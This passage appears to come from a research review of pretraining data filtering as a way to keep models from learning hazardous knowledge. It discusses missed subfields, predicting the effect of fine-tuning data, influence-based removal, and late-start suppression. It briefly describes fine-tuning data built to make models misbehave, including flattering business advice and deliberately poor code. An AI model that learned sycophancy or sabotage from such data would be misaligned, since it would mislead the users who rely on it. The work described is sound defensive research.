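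The researchers suggest that a filtered model only has to distinguish text it has trained on from text it hasn't. If so, refusals could fail on the subfields the filter missed. A model that has read hundreds of forum posts about poultry may treat a poultry question as familiar and answer it. Including every known subfield in the refusal examples should reduce this risk, but it can't help with a subfield nobody has thought of.

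### Selecting documents by their predicted effect

The remedies so far depend on recognizing what a document is about. A developer could instead try to predict what the model would learn from it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on fine-tuning data that makes models misbehave.

One system uses an AI agent to examine a dataset and report any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step rates how consistently and how broadly those patterns encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and in the model before fine-tuning. The system predicted the results of new training runs better than leading language models did when simply asked for a forecast.

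Chen and colleagues then gave these findings to a language model that judged examples one at a time. Half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, a quarter were flattering business advice, and a quarter were deliberately poor coding answers. The findings helped the model catch more of the harmful examples, including some of the coding answers it had tended to miss.

The benefit was less clear on real chat data that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Removing the flagged examples reduced bad answers on multiple-choice tests, but it did not consistently work better than removing the same number at random. In open-ended conversations, the improvement was within the margin of error.

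The system would not transfer easily to pretraining. Its agent reads 100 to 200 examples out of 1,000. If one document in 100,000 belongs to a missed subfield, a sample of 200 has a 0.2% chance of containing one. The experiments also concerned behaviour, which a dataset can change through a general pattern, whereas learning a technical fact may depend on a few specific documents.

Rathi and Radford propose removing training examples according to their estimated influence on a capability. In principle, a developer could remove the documents that most help a model answer questions about poultry diseases, including a spreadsheet or a Portuguese post that a subject classifier misses. To keep general biology, the developer could subtract each document's value for that domain from its influence score.

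Classifying documents by their estimated influence on a model would replace one set of blind spots with another. A model that hasn't connected Portuguese disease names to English ones may show no influence from Portuguese posts on its answers to English questions, even if a larger model would make the connection. Estimating influence for hundreds of millions of documents would also take a lot of compute. A developer would probably have to train a small model to predict it, and that model could fail on unfamiliar text just as a subject classifier does.

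### Blind spots found during training

If a developer finds a blind spot halfway through pretraining, correcting the filter may be too late to prevent most of the learning. Rathi and Radford found that, in models with up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. They delayed filtering for the whole medical domain, but the effect should be similar for a single missed subfield.

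Suppression can start partway through training. When Glarou and Jaggi started it 60% of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps, their 521-million-parameter model took 16 times as much medical text to retrain as it did after filtering alone, compared with 14 times when suppression ran from the start. The later start did more harm to the model's performance in biology. Most of these models trained on filtered text before suppression began. One trained on the unfiltered corpus instead, also with suppression starting at 60%, and it too became harder to retrain.

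A developer who discovers the missed poultry documents late could therefore remove them from the rest of the training data and add them to the suppression set. The model will already have learned from some of them, so the developer would still need to test what the model knows about poultry before releasing it.
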